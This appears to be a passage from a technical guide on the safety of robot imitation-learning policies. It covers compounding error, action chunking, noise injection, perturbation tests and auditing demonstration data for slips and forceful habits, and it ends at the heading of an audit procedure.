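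A single step can break a finger, so for injuries it makes more sense to count each rollout once, as harmful or harmless. The policy can add to the demonstrator's rate of harm only in rollouts where it departs from the demonstrator's actions, so it raises the chance of harm by at most $\varepsilon H$, which is 20 percentage points here. That is a weak guarantee for a ten-second task, and it doesn't limit how severe the harm could be.

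Simchowitz and colleagues also describe a more favorable 2024 result by Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra. It applies to training with the log loss, the loss in the behavior cloning formula above, and measures error over whole trajectories instead of at each step. Under its assumptions, the policy may perform no worse on longer tasks.

Both results suit choices from a fixed set, such as words or chess moves, where a policy can match the demonstrator exactly. A joint angle is continuous, so a policy that outputs 30.02 degrees when the demonstrator commanded 30 has technically made an error. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning a smooth curve from $n$ exact samples. The average error can shrink to about $1/n$, but the chance of missing the exact value stays at 100%. That makes $\varepsilon = 1$, so the bound for 200 steps is 40,000, which is useless when the cost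 can't exceed 200. Dividing the angles into bins would make exact matches possible, but the resulting rounding errors can also compound.

### When the physics multiplies the error

For a moving arm, it is more informative to follow the size of the error. A simple model is

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + 1\ \text{mm}$$

Here $e_t$ is the gripper's distance from where the demonstrator would have put it, and it starts at zero. At every step, the existing error shrinks or grows by a factor of $a$, and the policy adds a new error of 1 mm.

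| Growth factor $a$ | After 20 steps | After 40 steps | After 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.8 mm | 9.9 mm | 10 mm |
| 1 | 20 mm | 40 mm | 60 mm |
| 1.05 | 33 mm | 121 mm | 354 mm |

At $a = 0.9$ the error settles at 10 mm, because at that size each step removes a tenth of the error, or 1 mm, and the policy adds 1 mm. At $a = 1.05$ the error reaches about 354 mm after 60 steps, or three seconds at 20 steps per second. On recordings, the policy's error would be 1 mm in all three cases, so the training loss would be the same.

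The factor $a$ depends on both the object and the policy. A curved door handle can guide slightly misplaced fingers toward its middle, which keeps $a$ below 1. Pushing a jug off center turns it, which moves the point of contact farther off center and makes $a$ larger than 1. A policy that steers back toward the demonstrator's path lowers $a$, but if it overcorrects, each swing can be wider than the last.

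When errors grow, more accurate imitation delays a large error by less than one might expect. At $a = 1.05$ and 1 mm of new error per step, the total error passes 100 mm at step 37. A policy with a tenth of the new error per step passes 100 mm at step 81, only about two seconds later. The growth must stop eventually, but it may stop because the robot hits the glass jug or somebody's arm.

### Why stable machines don't prevent it

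Errors can grow exponentially even when the robot is stable. Simchowitz and colleagues study systems in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody corrects the system and when the demonstrator controls it. They prove that for some of these systems, the error in execution must be larger than the best achievable error on the demonstrator's data by a factor proportional to $1.05^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps, until the execution error reaches a ceiling. Over 200 steps, $1.05^H$ is about 17,000.

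The theorem covers every learning method that uses only recorded demonstrations, including reinforcement learning from recordings, as long as the resulting policy is "simple". A policy is simple if it depends only on the current state, its average action changes smoothly with that state, and any random noise it adds has the same distribution in every state.

The proof uses two imaginary machines, A and B, whose demonstrations look identical. Each can deviate from its path in two directions, say forward and sideways. The recordings show the demonstrators correcting forward deviations in the same way on both machines. They show no sideways deviations, because the demonstrators never make any.

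Left alone, machine A is stable because a sideways deviation causes a forward one, which pushes the sideways deviation back. The demonstrator's forward correction cancels this push. Machine A's demonstrator would compensate with a strong sideways correction, but that correction never appears in the data. A policy that copies the forward correction therefore removes the push that kept machine A stable, without learning the sideways correction that should replace it.

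Let $k$ be the policy's sideways response to each unit of sideways deviation. For one choice of the constants in the proof, machine A multiplies the deviation by $1.5 + k$ at every step and machine B multiplies it by $-0.875 + k$. Setting $k = -1.5$ removes the deviation on A in one step but makes it grow 2.375-fold per step on B, alternating in direction. Setting $k = 0.875$ removes it on B but makes it grow by the same factor on A. With the best compromise, $k = -0.3125$, the deviation still grows by about 19% per step on both machines, or 31-fold over 20 steps. Doing nothing would be safe on either machine, but it would not imitate the demonstrator.

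A small error elsewhere in the task can be enough to make errors grow. In simulations of a system built on this idea, the loss on held-out demonstrations fell throughout training while the error in rollouts rose. Random commands eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system was stable and random commands didn't feed its errors back into it. Simchowitz and colleagues designed the system to be hard, so the result shows that behavior can get worse as the loss improves, but not how often this happens on real robot arms.

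Policies that are not simple can avoid this problem. A policy with memory can apply a correction and identify which machine it is controlling from whether the deviation shrinks. Executing actions in chunks also helps. A response that changes sharply with the size of the deviation can help too, as can state-dependent noise, although the noise has a less favorable effect on safety than on the average outcome.

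Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional example in which the policy applies one of two opposite corrections at each step, at random and with equal probability. If the uncorrected error would grow by 5% per step, one correction erases it and the other multiplies it by 2.1. After ten steps, the error is gone in all but about one in 1,024 rollouts, but in that one it is almost 1,700 times as large as at the start. An evaluator who looks only at typical rollouts would see a great improvement and miss the rare one that could endanger somebody standing next to the arm.

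Better data is a more dependable remedy. Ordinary behavior cloning avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrator's states vary enough in every direction and the demonstrator reliably corrects disturbances. This holds even for a system that is unstable without control, such as a humanoid that has to keep its balance.

Without such variation, instability makes the errors worse. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for some unstable systems, no method that learns only from the demonstrations can avoid error growth proportional to $2^H$, up to a ceiling, where $H$ is the number of steps. This holds even if the policy uses memory, randomness or sharp changes in its actions. At that rate, an error of a hundredth of a millimeter grows to about a centimeter in ten steps. The result describes worst cases in which the system has enough independent directions of movement for the task length, so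 it doesn't imply that every balancing robot will fall.

### What drift looks like in a VLA

The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested policies on 50 simulated household tasks that took 6.6 minutes on average, or nearly 12,000 steps at 30 steps per second. For a task of that length, the quadratic bound is lower than the maximum cost only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00008.

*Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the winning entry, an adapted version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5. The entry earned 26% of the available credit, including partial credit, and fully completed about 12% of the episodes. The robot often finished parts of long tasks, so its errors did not match the worst case, in which one mistake ruins every later step.

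The team labeled the reasons for failure on 15 of the 50 tasks. Clumsiness in picking up or releasing objects accounted for about a third of failures. Doing steps in the wrong order came next, followed by strange behavior that the team attributed to situations outside the training data. Less common reasons included a robot falling backward while squatting, an arm getting stuck without the policy responding, and "catastrophic" errors that left too much of a mess to finish the task.

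Only the strange behavior is fairly direct evidence of drift, and the team judged even that behavior's cause just by watching. A clumsy grasp may result from accumulated error or simply from imprecise control. The labels describe failed tasks, not damage, though a real humanoid that fell backward could injure someone.

The method of recording demonstrations probably made drift worse. When an operator failed at a step, the simulator reset to the start of that step, so the recordings contained successes and almost no recoveries. Larchenko and colleagues report that small deviations from these ideal paths often led the policy to output random actions or freeze. In a common example, the gripper closed on empty air and the robot got stuck. The demonstrators had hardly ever reopened an empty gripper, so the policy didn't either.

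The team added a rule that opened the gripper fully if it was closed at a stage of the task where it had never been closed in the demonstrations. This roughly doubled the success rate on selected tasks where failed grasps were common. The rule treats a closed gripper at such a stage as a failed grasp, without checking that the gripper is empty. It could make a real robot drop a hot pan if the robot was running behind schedule.

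Training on all 50 tasks together also produced some recovery behaviors, such as picking up fallen objects, that single-task policies did not show. A developer who fine-tunes a robot foundation model on a narrow set of perfect demonstrations should therefore check whether it still recovers as well as before.

### Adding noise while people demonstrate

Demonstrations can include recoveries even when the demonstrator makes no mistakes. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyze a method called noise injection in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. In some demonstrations, a computer adds a small random movement to each of the demonstrator's commands before the robot executes it. At the microwave, this might push the gripper five millimeters to the left of the handle. The demonstrator steers back to the right, which adds an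 example of correcting that error to the dataset.

The computer has to record the demonstrator's intended command without the noise, or the policy will learn to copy the random movements. In tests on a simulated running robot, training on the noisy commands ruined performance at high noise levels, while training on the intended commands improved it.

The dataset also needs some undisturbed demonstrations. Noise can shift the whole path, so a policy trained only on noisy runs might be inaccurate on the normal path. For an even mixture of noisy and undisturbed demonstrations, Zhang and colleagues prove that the error over a rollout is at most proportional to the horizon times the error on the training data. The proof covers systems that are unstable without control, but it requires smooth dynamics and a demonstrator who stabilizes the system. Random noise is useful because it pushes the system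 farthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so the data varies most in those directions.

In simulated running tasks, noise injection did about as well as methods that repeatedly collected more data from the demonstrator. The demonstrators in those tests were trained policies, which respond at every step. A person takes a few tenths of a second to react and can't correct for 50 disturbances per second, so slower disturbances may be better for teleoperation. The assumption of smooth dynamics also fails when a gripper suddenly touches a door.

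Noise injection makes a real arm move in unintended ways, so the developer should replace the glass jug with a plastic one and keep people out of reach. The policy also learns to recover only from errors about as large as the noise. If the examples only correct errors of five millimeters, the policy doesn't learn from them what to do after it has knocked something over.

### Why action chunks help

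Policies usually succeed more often when they execute several actions (a "chunk") before using a new observation, even though this seems like a poor way to correct errors. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the stability of the arm. Many robots have a fast low-level controller that pulls the joints toward the latest commanded position. If the arm is stable in this way, a mistake can fade during the chunk, before it affects the policy's next decision.

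When a policy predicts and executes actions in long enough chunks, its error over a rollout provably stays within a fixed multiple of its error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. The proof assumes that the policy would be stable in the system it has implicitly learned to predict. The robot must also execute the chunk, so the guarantee doesn't cover a policy that predicts 16 actions and uses only the first. In a simulated tool-hanging task, executing somewhat longer chunks greatly increased success. Chunking was disastrous on a simulated running robot, which isn't stable without feedback.

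Lazzati and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the policy's input. They tested delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step using an observation from several steps earlier. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, policies that used the current observation for each action succeeded in 68.9% of rollouts. Chunking raised the success rate to 89.2%, and a delayed policy raised it to 94.0%.

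A delayed observation can be useful because the robot had drifted less when the camera recorded it. It can also help a policy reproduce pauses in human demonstrations. In one task, demonstrators stopped for several steps after reaching a drawer handle. The images hardly change during the pause, so a policy that receives only the current image can't determine how long the robot has been waiting. It can predict when to pull if it receives an image recorded before the pause.

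Delay alone did not always match chunking. On the tool-hanging task, single-step control succeeded in 28.0% of rollouts, a delayed policy in 51.6% and chunking in 75.2%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest of chunking's benefit to "implicit ensembling". A policy trained on chunks learns to predict the same action from observations of many different ages, which works somewhat like combining several policies with different weaknesses. Choosing the observation's age at random at each step raised success to 71.8%, nearly matching chunking. The same approach matched or exceeded chunking on three tasks with a real arm, in tests of 50 rollouts per task and method.

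The experiments ran at 15 to 20 steps per second. At 50 to 60 steps per second, delayed policies no longer matched chunking, so the explanation is less complete for a model like π0.7, which runs at 50.

Their mathematics is also more useful for explaining chunks than for certifying a robot. Under one set of assumptions, chunks or delays of $k$ steps reduce the worst-case growth factor from $2^H$ to about $(k+1)^{H/k}$. For $H = 60$ and $k = 10$, the factor falls from about $10^{18}$ to 1.8 million, which is still far too large to support a safety claim. If each command sets an absolute position, which largely overrides earlier errors, the factor is roughly $H^2$ (3,600) without chunks or delays and $H^2/k$ (360) with them.

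### Do errors actually shrink?

An evaluator can measure whether the arm absorbs errors. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, injected small errors into single actions across twelve simulated tasks and tracked the effects. In one version, the robot replayed the remaining actions without responding to the error. In the other, tested on ten of the tasks, the policy chose a new action at every step.

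For each starting state, Goyal compared disturbed runs with an undisturbed one and fitted the rate at which they separated. Goyal classed a state as expanding if the fitted rate meant that the separation at least doubled over the measurement window, and as contracting if it meant that the separation shrank by at least half. In both cases, the rate also had to be distinguishable from statistical noise. Goyal classed all other states as unresolved.

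When the robot replayed demonstrators' actions for 24 steps, between 3% and 31% of states were expanding, depending on the task, and at most 5.5% were contracting. Most were unresolved, but not necessarily stable. An error that grows by half and then stays that size is unresolved under this rule, though it may be large enough to make the robot hit the jug.

Goyal also tested GR00T, in its N1.5 version, on four kitchen tasks. The table gives the shares for chunks that the model itself produced.

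| Task | Expanding over 24 steps | Contracting over 24 steps | Expanding over 8 steps | Contracting over 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open cabinet | 6.6% | 4.1% | 81.6% | 1.3% |
| Open drawer | 13.5% | 4.6% | 76.0% | 2.2% |
| Counter to cabinet | 10.6% | 3.5% | 83.4% | 0.4% |
| Turn on sink faucet | 13.8% | 0.8% | 82.2% | 4.0% |

The two windows differ so much because errors typically grew during the first few steps and then leveled off. The 24-step figures alone could make the model look fairly safe, while the 8-step figures alone could suggest that its errors grow without limit. The early growth matters most when the gripper is already close to something.

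Choosing new actions at every step often stopped errors from clearly growing, but errors clearly shrank in only 3 to 88 states per task, out of several hundred or more. Almost no states had errors that grew during replay but shrank when the policy could respond. Few recoveries in the demonstrations could explain this, but the experiment didn't vary the demonstrations to test that.

Goyal's results cast doubt on the assumption that an arm absorbs errors at a steady rate throughout a task. They don't refute the proof by Zhang and colleagues, whose definition of stability allows an error to grow at first as long as it eventually fades. The type of command may also affect whether an error persists. Replaying relative commands, such as "move two centimeters left", preserves an earlier offset, whereas a command to go to an absolute position can remove it.

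Chunking can raise success rates for the reasons Lazzati and colleagues found, even if the physics doesn't correct the errors. A higher success rate therefore doesn't show that the robot will return to its path after a disturbance.

### How far a hand moves during a chunk

Chunks also create a direct safety risk. If a policy executes 16 actions at 20 steps per second, it goes 0.8 seconds without using a new image. A hand moving at 0.5 meters per second travels 40 centimeters in that time, enough to go from beside the microwave to the gap between the door and its frame. Unless a separate stop intervenes, the arm finishes the chunk without responding to the hand.

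In general, the longest blind time is the number of executed actions divided by the control rate, plus any time the computer needs to produce the next chunk. If the arm and the hand move toward each other at 0.5 meters per second each, the distance between them shrinks by 80 centimeters in 0.8 seconds.

Delayed policies, which act on older observations, reduce compounding error but also respond late to anything that has just changed. A policy that always uses an observation from ten steps ago takes at least ten steps to respond when a hand appears, even though it computes a new action at every step.

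Developers sometimes make the robot execute a chunk of predicted actions faster. Larchenko and colleagues compressed 26 predicted actions into 20 steps, which made the robot move 1.3 times as fast and gave it more attempts within the time limit. It then moved for about 0.67 seconds between observations. In the spring model that ISO/TS 15066 uses for collisions, contact force is proportional to speed, so the same speedup on a real arm would raise the force of an impact by 30%. An evaluator therefore needs to test the robot at the speed it will run in use, since the demonstrations may have been slower.

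Shorter chunks reduce the blind time, but a new image helps only if the policy responds to it correctly. If nobody reached toward the microwave in any demonstration, the policy has had no example of stopping for a hand. A proximity sensor or a force limit in the low-level controller can act mid-chunk, without depending on the policy. Either one still takes time to react, and the arm needs distance to brake. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the hand moves five centimeters before braking starts.

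### A perturbation test for a particular robot

An evaluator can turn Goyal's method into a practical safety test by combining the error growth rates with the locations of people and fragile objects. The test is easiest to run in a simulator that can save and restore an exact state.

1. Run the policy and save states from throughout the task, including moments of contact and moments when the arm passes something fragile. States from demonstrations alone would leave out places that only the policy reaches.
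2. Choose a realistic size for the disturbance. Goyal used the policy's typical action error on held-out demonstrations.
3. From each saved state, disturb only the first action. Replay the remaining actions in one set of runs, and let the policy choose new ones in another. Compare each disturbed run with an undisturbed run that uses the same random numbers, so that the policy's own randomness doesn't look like growth. Goyal used eight disturbed runs per state.
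4. Measure the separation $d_j$ after $j$ steps and fit the straight line $\log d_j \approx \alpha + \lambda j$. A positive slope $\lambda$ means that the error is growing, and a negative one means that it is shrinking.
5. Report the results for a short and a long window, and keep the unresolved states separate from the contracting ones.
6. For every state, list the distance to the nearest fragile object and to any place where a person could reasonably put a hand or face.

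The last step matters because a state where errors grow may be harmless if nothing is nearby. Suppose an error starts at 5 mm and grows at $\lambda = 0.1$ per step for eight steps. It reaches $5e^{0.8}$, or about 11 mm, which is enough to hit a jug 8 mm away but not one 30 cm away. If the jug is 4 mm away, the initial 5 mm error is enough to hit it even without growth. The evaluator should therefore rank states by the predicted error divided by the available clearance. The evaluator should not extend the fitted growth beyond the window, since growth often levels off.

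If errors grow during replay but shrink when the policy can respond, shorter chunks are worth trying. If they grow in both cases, shortening the chunks won't solve the problem. The developer could instead collect demonstrations of recovery from that part of the task, slow the arm down there, or move the jug. The evaluator should repeat the test after each change, because a policy trained on new data may drift somewhere else.

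The simulator can also measure harm directly. A damage score or a force sensor on a dummy hand would show whether a disturbed run does harm that the undisturbed run doesn't. When the robot touches something, these measures are more informative than distance, because a two-millimeter error against a rigid door can produce a large force but little movement.

Two undisturbed runs on a real arm will never match exactly, so the evaluator first has to measure how far they diverge. The test should use unbreakable copies of the objects, with nobody in reach and low limits on speed and force. Goyal's disturbances changed only the direction and distance of a movement, so a test that copies them exactly will miss some important errors. An evaluator should also try rotating the wrist slightly and opening the gripper a few steps early, an error that could make the robot drop a bowl of soup.

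Goyal trained a separate program to recognize expanding states from camera images and joint readings, which might allow such a test where there is no simulator. For states from demonstrations and rollouts, where there were enough examples to judge, it ranked a randomly chosen expanding state above a contracting one 63% to 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But this score excludes the unresolved states, which were the majority over 24 steps, so the program isn't ready to be used alone to decide when a robot is safe to continue.

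## Finding mistakes and risky habits in the demonstrations

A policy can do harm by copying its demonstrations closely, as well as by drifting from them. For example, it may slam a door because a demonstrator did. An audit of the recordings can find such behavior before anyone trains a policy on them.

### Four things an audit may find

A slip is an error the demonstrator didn't intend, such as letting the gripper slide off a door handle and into a glass jug. Slips tend to be rare and to differ from one another, so a large dataset dilutes them. A fine-tuning dataset of fewer than 200 examples dilutes them less.

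After a slip, the demonstrator recovers by backing the gripper away, lining it up and trying again. The policy learns how to correct errors from these recoveries, so an auditor should try to keep them even when discarding the slip.

A forceful habit means finishing the task by overpowering whatever resists. One demonstrator may yank the door until the hinge stops it, and another may shove a bottle aside to fit a cereal box onto a crowded shelf.

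Conflicting styles are different ways of doing the same task, each of which may be safe. Suppose half the demonstrators move the gripper past the jug 10 centimeters to its left and half pass 10 centimeters to its right. A policy that outputs a single best guess and trains on squared error learns the average of the two paths, which goes straight into the jug. Diffusion policies, which refine random noise into an action chunk, can represent both styles, but they may use only the more common one.

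One recording is often not enough to distinguish a slip from a habit, so it helps to group the recordings by demonstrator. A hard yank in one of someone's 50 recordings is probably a slip, but the same yank in 40 of them is a habit.

### Why success labels miss excess force

The simplest way to clean a dataset is to keep only the demonstrations that reached the goal. This removes mistakes that made the task fail, but it keeps forceful habits, such as slamming a door open, because those demonstrations can still reach the goal.

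Keeping only successful demonstrations can make risky habits more common in the data. Suppose a dataset has 50 gentle and 50 forceful attempts to open a sticky door, and 60% of the gentle ones and 90% of the forceful ones succeed. Filtering by success leaves 30 gentle and 45 forceful demonstrations, so the forceful share rises from 50% to 60%.

The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes a dataset in which a two-armed robot retrieves a book. The robot succeeded in all 150 recordings, so filtering out failures would not have removed the 100 that contained unnecessary movements, such as tugging at the wrong book.

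Demonstrators may not know that they are using too much force. Many teleoperation controllers move just as freely when the robot is jammed against something as when it is in empty air. Many arms hold a commanded position roughly as a spring would. At a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per meter, an arm commanded to move a door five centimeters past its stop will push with 50 newtons. The door stays where it is, so the images show nothing unusual. But the dataset stores the command, and a policy that copies it will also push with 50 newtons, even though nobody recorded a force.

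Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, measured how much a sense of touch changes demonstrations. They kept the operator, controller and task the same, switched only the force feedback on or off, and recorded 162 insertions of a two-pin plug in each condition. The peak force averaged 10.0 newtons with feedback and 16.7 without. Its spread rose from 2.2 to 7.1 newtons, so some of the insertions without feedback used much more force than average. On four other connectors, fewer than 30% of attempts without feedback succeeded, which was too few to train on.

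Their policy succeeded in 29 of 30 rollouts when trained on the demonstrations with feedback, and in 21 of 30 when trained on the others. These counts of successful insertions don't show whether the first policy also pushed more gently. Both average forces are also far below the 140-newton limit for a trapped hand. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how people handle plugs, but little evidence about injury.

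*ACE-F* (2025) found something similar in simulation. Force feedback helped demonstrators most when they wiped a table, because it let them regulate how hard they pressed. The policy trained on those demonstrations also improved, but by less.

### Showing demonstrators the damage

A simulator can show demonstrators the damage they are doing even if they can't feel it. Balaji and colleagues tested this with their 100-point health score. Operators performed five tasks: putting a cereal box on a shelf that also held bottles and a wineglass, lifting an egg, adding a log to a lit fireplace, pouring water near a laptop, and wiping a countertop.

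In half of the demonstrations, the operators saw a live health bar for every tracked object, and the software could also tint damaged objects red. In the other half, they saw only the ordinary video. The bars showed damage outside the camera's view, such as when a wine bottle fell behind furniture.

For each task, the team trained policies on five versions of the data:

| Training set | Demonstrations used |
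|---|---|
| All data | Everything, with and without the display |
| With display | Only those recorded with health bars |
| Without display | Only those recorded with ordinary video |
| Filtered episodes | All data, minus every episode in which any object's health fell below 95 |
| Filtered moments | All data, minus the time steps that led to damage above a threshold within the next eight steps |

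Each policy then ran 30 rollouts, with the same health limit of 95 for safe completion. Policies trained on all the data, or only on demonstrations without the display, usually finished the task but often did damage. Policies trained on the other three sets finished safely substantially more often, with little drop in their overall completion rates.

The clearest case was wiping, where the policy trained on all the data wiped the countertop every time but did so safely only 35% of the time. The appendix lists compression of the robot as the main damage expected in this task, so in the unsafe rollouts the arm probably pressed too hard, rather than the countertop cracking. The 35% figure must be approximate, because 10 safe rollouts out of 30 would be 33% and 11 would be 37%.

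On the shelf, the training data affected where the policy put the box. The policy trained without the display kept pushing toward the fragile objects, while the one trained on filtered episodes more often moved toward a paper bag, which it could safely bump.

The size of the dataset is unclear because the appendix lists 360 demonstrations across the five tasks, while the main text gives totals of 90 and 450 in different places. The training sets also differ in size, since the set with the display is half of the full data and filtering removes a further, unstated amount. Some of the small losses in completion could therefore come from less training data.

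An auditor can't assume that a policy will cause harm at the same rate as its demonstrations. In a related experiment, Balaji and colleagues used 25 safe and 25 unsafe demonstrations to teach a policy to move a cup of water. The policy completed the task in every rollout, but did so safely in only 20%, even though half of the demonstrations were safe. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for damage then raised safe completion to 100%. On the cereal-box task, a lighter form of reinforcement learning, which changed only the random noise that the policy starts from, raised safe completion from 13% to 33%.

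### The result on a real arm

Balaji and colleagues also moved policies for two of the tasks, shelving and pouring, from the simulator to a Franka arm, a common research robot. They compared policies trained on filtered episodes with policies trained on demonstrations recorded without the display, and tested each method 10 times per task.

| Outcome | Without display | Filtered episodes |
|---|---|---|
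| Completed the task | 70% (14 of 20) | 75% (15 of 20) |
| Completed it safely | 5% (1 of 20) | 65% (13 of 20) |
| Behaved unsafely | 75% (15 of 20) | 15% (3 of 20) |

Of the 14 trials that the first method completed, 13 were not safe.

A difference of 12 unsafe trials out of 20 is too large to be luck. The remaining rate of unsafe trials is much less certain, because 3 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 36%. Observers also judged the damage by eye, which can introduce bias if they know which policy is running.

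The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. The filtered set drew on demonstrations made both with and without the display, so the improvement may come partly from more careful demonstrators. And the policies received the objects' positions directly instead of camera images, so they avoided the errors that come from locating a laptop in an image.

### Tracing bad rollouts back to demonstrations

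Some demonstrations look faultless but still teach the policy to do something harmful. An auditor can look for them by tracing the policy's bad rollouts back to the demonstrations that influenced them. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) does this with influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more.

They first train a policy on all the demonstrations and run it $m$ times. Each rollout $\tau_i$ gets a score $R(\tau_i)$ of 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. The estimated influence of a demonstration $\xi$ on the policy's average score is

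$$\Psi(\xi) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R(\tau_i)\,\bar{\psi}_i, \qquad \bar{\psi}_i = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{x\in\tau_i}\sum_{z\in\xi} \psi(x,z)$$

$$\psi(x,z) = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)^{\top}\, G^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z)$$

Here $\bar{\psi}_i$ is the demonstration's influence on the actions in rollout $i$, averaged over its $H$ steps. Each $x$ is a situation-action pair from the rollout, and each $z$ is one from the demonstration. $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the rollout's action in that situation, and $\ell$ is the training loss on the demonstrated pair. Giving that pair more weight in training shifts the parameters in a direction that lowers its loss, and $\psi$ estimates whether the same shift makes the rollout's action more likely. The matrix $G$ is the curvature of the total loss, and it accounts for how strongly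 the rest of the data constrains each parameter.

Suppose a policy has two successful rollouts and two failed ones. A demonstration's influence on the actions, averaged over the steps of each rollout, is 0.2 and 0.1 for the successes and 0.5 and 0.4 for the failures. The demonstration's score is (0.2 + 0.1 − 0.5 − 0.4)/4, or −0.15. On average, it made the actions in all four rollouts more likely, but it had more influence on those in the failed rollouts, so it is a candidate for removal. Calculating the score doesn't require training a new policy without each demonstration in turn, which would be far too slow.

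In the Bookshelf test, a real arm had to pull out a book. The demonstrators pulled it horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book was stacked on top. Both motions were equally common in the data, but horizontal pulls appeared more often in front of a white background. When the background was white at test time, the policy often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and that book fell. The policy succeeded in 44% of 25 rollouts. Agia and colleagues used their scores to trace the failures to the demonstrations of horizontal pulls in front of white. A policy trained on the rebalanced data succeeded 84% of the time.

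Each of those demonstrations was a reasonable way to pull out a book with nothing on top. Only the pattern across the dataset was misleading, so an auditor watching the recordings one at a time would have approved them all.

The same method can help when demonstrations show conflicting ways to do a task. In another test, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle, and the data contained twice as many demonstrations of sliding the bin as of picking it up and placing it. The testers shifted the weight inside the bin without changing its appearance, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. After curation by influence, the policy picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of rollouts. Two methods that favored consistent motion did not fix the problem, because the pick-and-place demonstrations varied more and so ranked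 lower.

The score $R$ is the method's weak point for a safety audit because it measures task success rather than harm. The falling book counted against the policy because it spoiled the task. A rollout that completed the task by slamming a door would score 1, so the method would tend to keep the demonstrations that taught the slam. The derivation works for other scores too, so an auditor could assign −1 to any rollout that exceeds a harm threshold, though Agia and colleagues did not test this. It would also require rollouts that do harm, so it would be better to use a simulator or unbreakable objects. Agia and colleagues used 25 rollouts per task on the real arm and 100 in simulation.

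### Curation scores that measure something else

Uneven quality in human demonstrations is an old problem. Robomimic, a benchmark from 2021, includes sets of 300 demonstrations per task from several people, with quality labels such as low, medium and high. Agia and colleagues found that selecting the demonstrations with the best labels did not always produce the best policy. About 15% of the data was enough for the Lift task, while removing almost any demonstration from the Square task lowered the success rate.

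Newer methods are compared mainly by how often the robot succeeds at its task. *TUCO* (2026) builds on CUPID's influence scores but also favors demonstrations whose effects differ from those already chosen, to avoid near-copies. In its test on a real robot, each method picked 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations to combine with 10 real ones. Across three tasks with 40 trials each, the robot succeeded in 85.8% of trials with TUCO's selection, 73.3% with CUPID's, and 62.5% with that of a third method, DataMIL. A random selection gave 25.8%, as did using all 1,200. Success varied widely by task, with DataMIL reaching 100% on one and 22.5% on another.

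Other methods score the motion itself and need no rollouts. *Learning from the Best* (2026) reports that filtering demonstrations by smoothness raised success by 16% on Transport, a two-armed robomimic task, while using only 50 of the 300 demonstrations. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks demonstrations by the frequencies in their motion, which reveal the inefficient control typical of novices.

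None of these results is about damage, and a smoothness score could even rate a damaging demonstration above a harmless one. Someone can crush a wineglass with one slow, even squeeze, while a harmless recovery from a missed grasp involves stopping, backing up and trying again. *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026) tested whether scoring each phase of a task with its own metric would work better. This approach performed worst of three strategies on two of three contact-heavy tasks. The paper recommends looking for a single metric that reveals the defect in question. Measured force is the natural candidate for detecting excess force.

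### Does filtering remove the recoveries?

A serious objection to all of this filtering is that demonstrations with slips are also the ones with recoveries, so a policy trained on the cleaner dataset may drift and be unable to return to the intended motion.

Policies seem to need those examples. In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained policies for four tabletop tasks and started some rollouts from a failed state, in which something had already gone wrong. With 50 successful demonstrations per task, the policies succeeded in 37.5% of rollouts from a normal start and in none from a failed state. Adding 50 demonstrations of the robot recovering raised these rates to 56.3% and 52.5%. Extra data alone doesn't explain the gain, because adding 300 recordings of people doing the task successfully with their own hands left recovery at zero. The test used 20 rollouts per task for each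 kind of start, and the failed states resembled those in the training data.

Whether a filter removes recoveries depends on what it measures. If the gripper misses the handle, touches nothing and tries again, the episode passes a filter based on harm but might fail one based on smoothness. If a slip breaks something, a harm filter that removes whole episodes also removes the recovery, while one that removes individual moments can delete the slip and keep the recovery.

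Filtering by moment can miss the mistake that led to the damage, and it can remove every example of a necessary step. Balaji and colleagues chose a window of eight steps because their policy predicts eight actions at a time, so the filter removes the examples whose predicted actions would lead directly to damage. If a demonstrator grips a bowl badly and drops it two seconds later, the bad grip may fall outside the window and stay in the data. And if every demonstrator slams the door through its last ten centimeters, deleting those moments leaves no example of how to finish opening it.

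In Balaji and colleagues' experiment, both filters improved safety with little loss in task completion. The test rollouts varied the position and size of the objects but did not deliberately start from failed states. The filtered policies may be worse at recovering from such states, and this test could have missed it.

Correcting data is often better than deleting it. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) looked for recordings whose written instruction did not match the motion. In one set of real-robot tasks, removing these recordings raised average success from 73.8% to 78.8%, while correcting their instructions raised it to 90.0%. Removal left too few examples of placing objects, and success at placing was only 40%. Correcting a recording of someone slamming a door takes more work than rewriting an instruction, because someone has to record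 a new, gentle demonstration.

Harmful recordings can also help a robot avoid repeating failures. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses failed attempts, such as unstable grasps and collisions, to train a planner that estimates how likely each proposed step is to succeed. The planner can reject a step that resembles past failures.

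Keeping every recovery in the demonstrations can also be dangerous. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) reports that policies trained on corrections people made after an error frequently performed recoveries when nothing was wrong. Opening the gripper to try again is harmless when it is empty, but could burn someone if it is holding a bowl of hot soup.

### An audit procedure

The following steps are for a developer or evaluator who can still change the training data. Someone who receives a finished policy can ask for the results of the first four.

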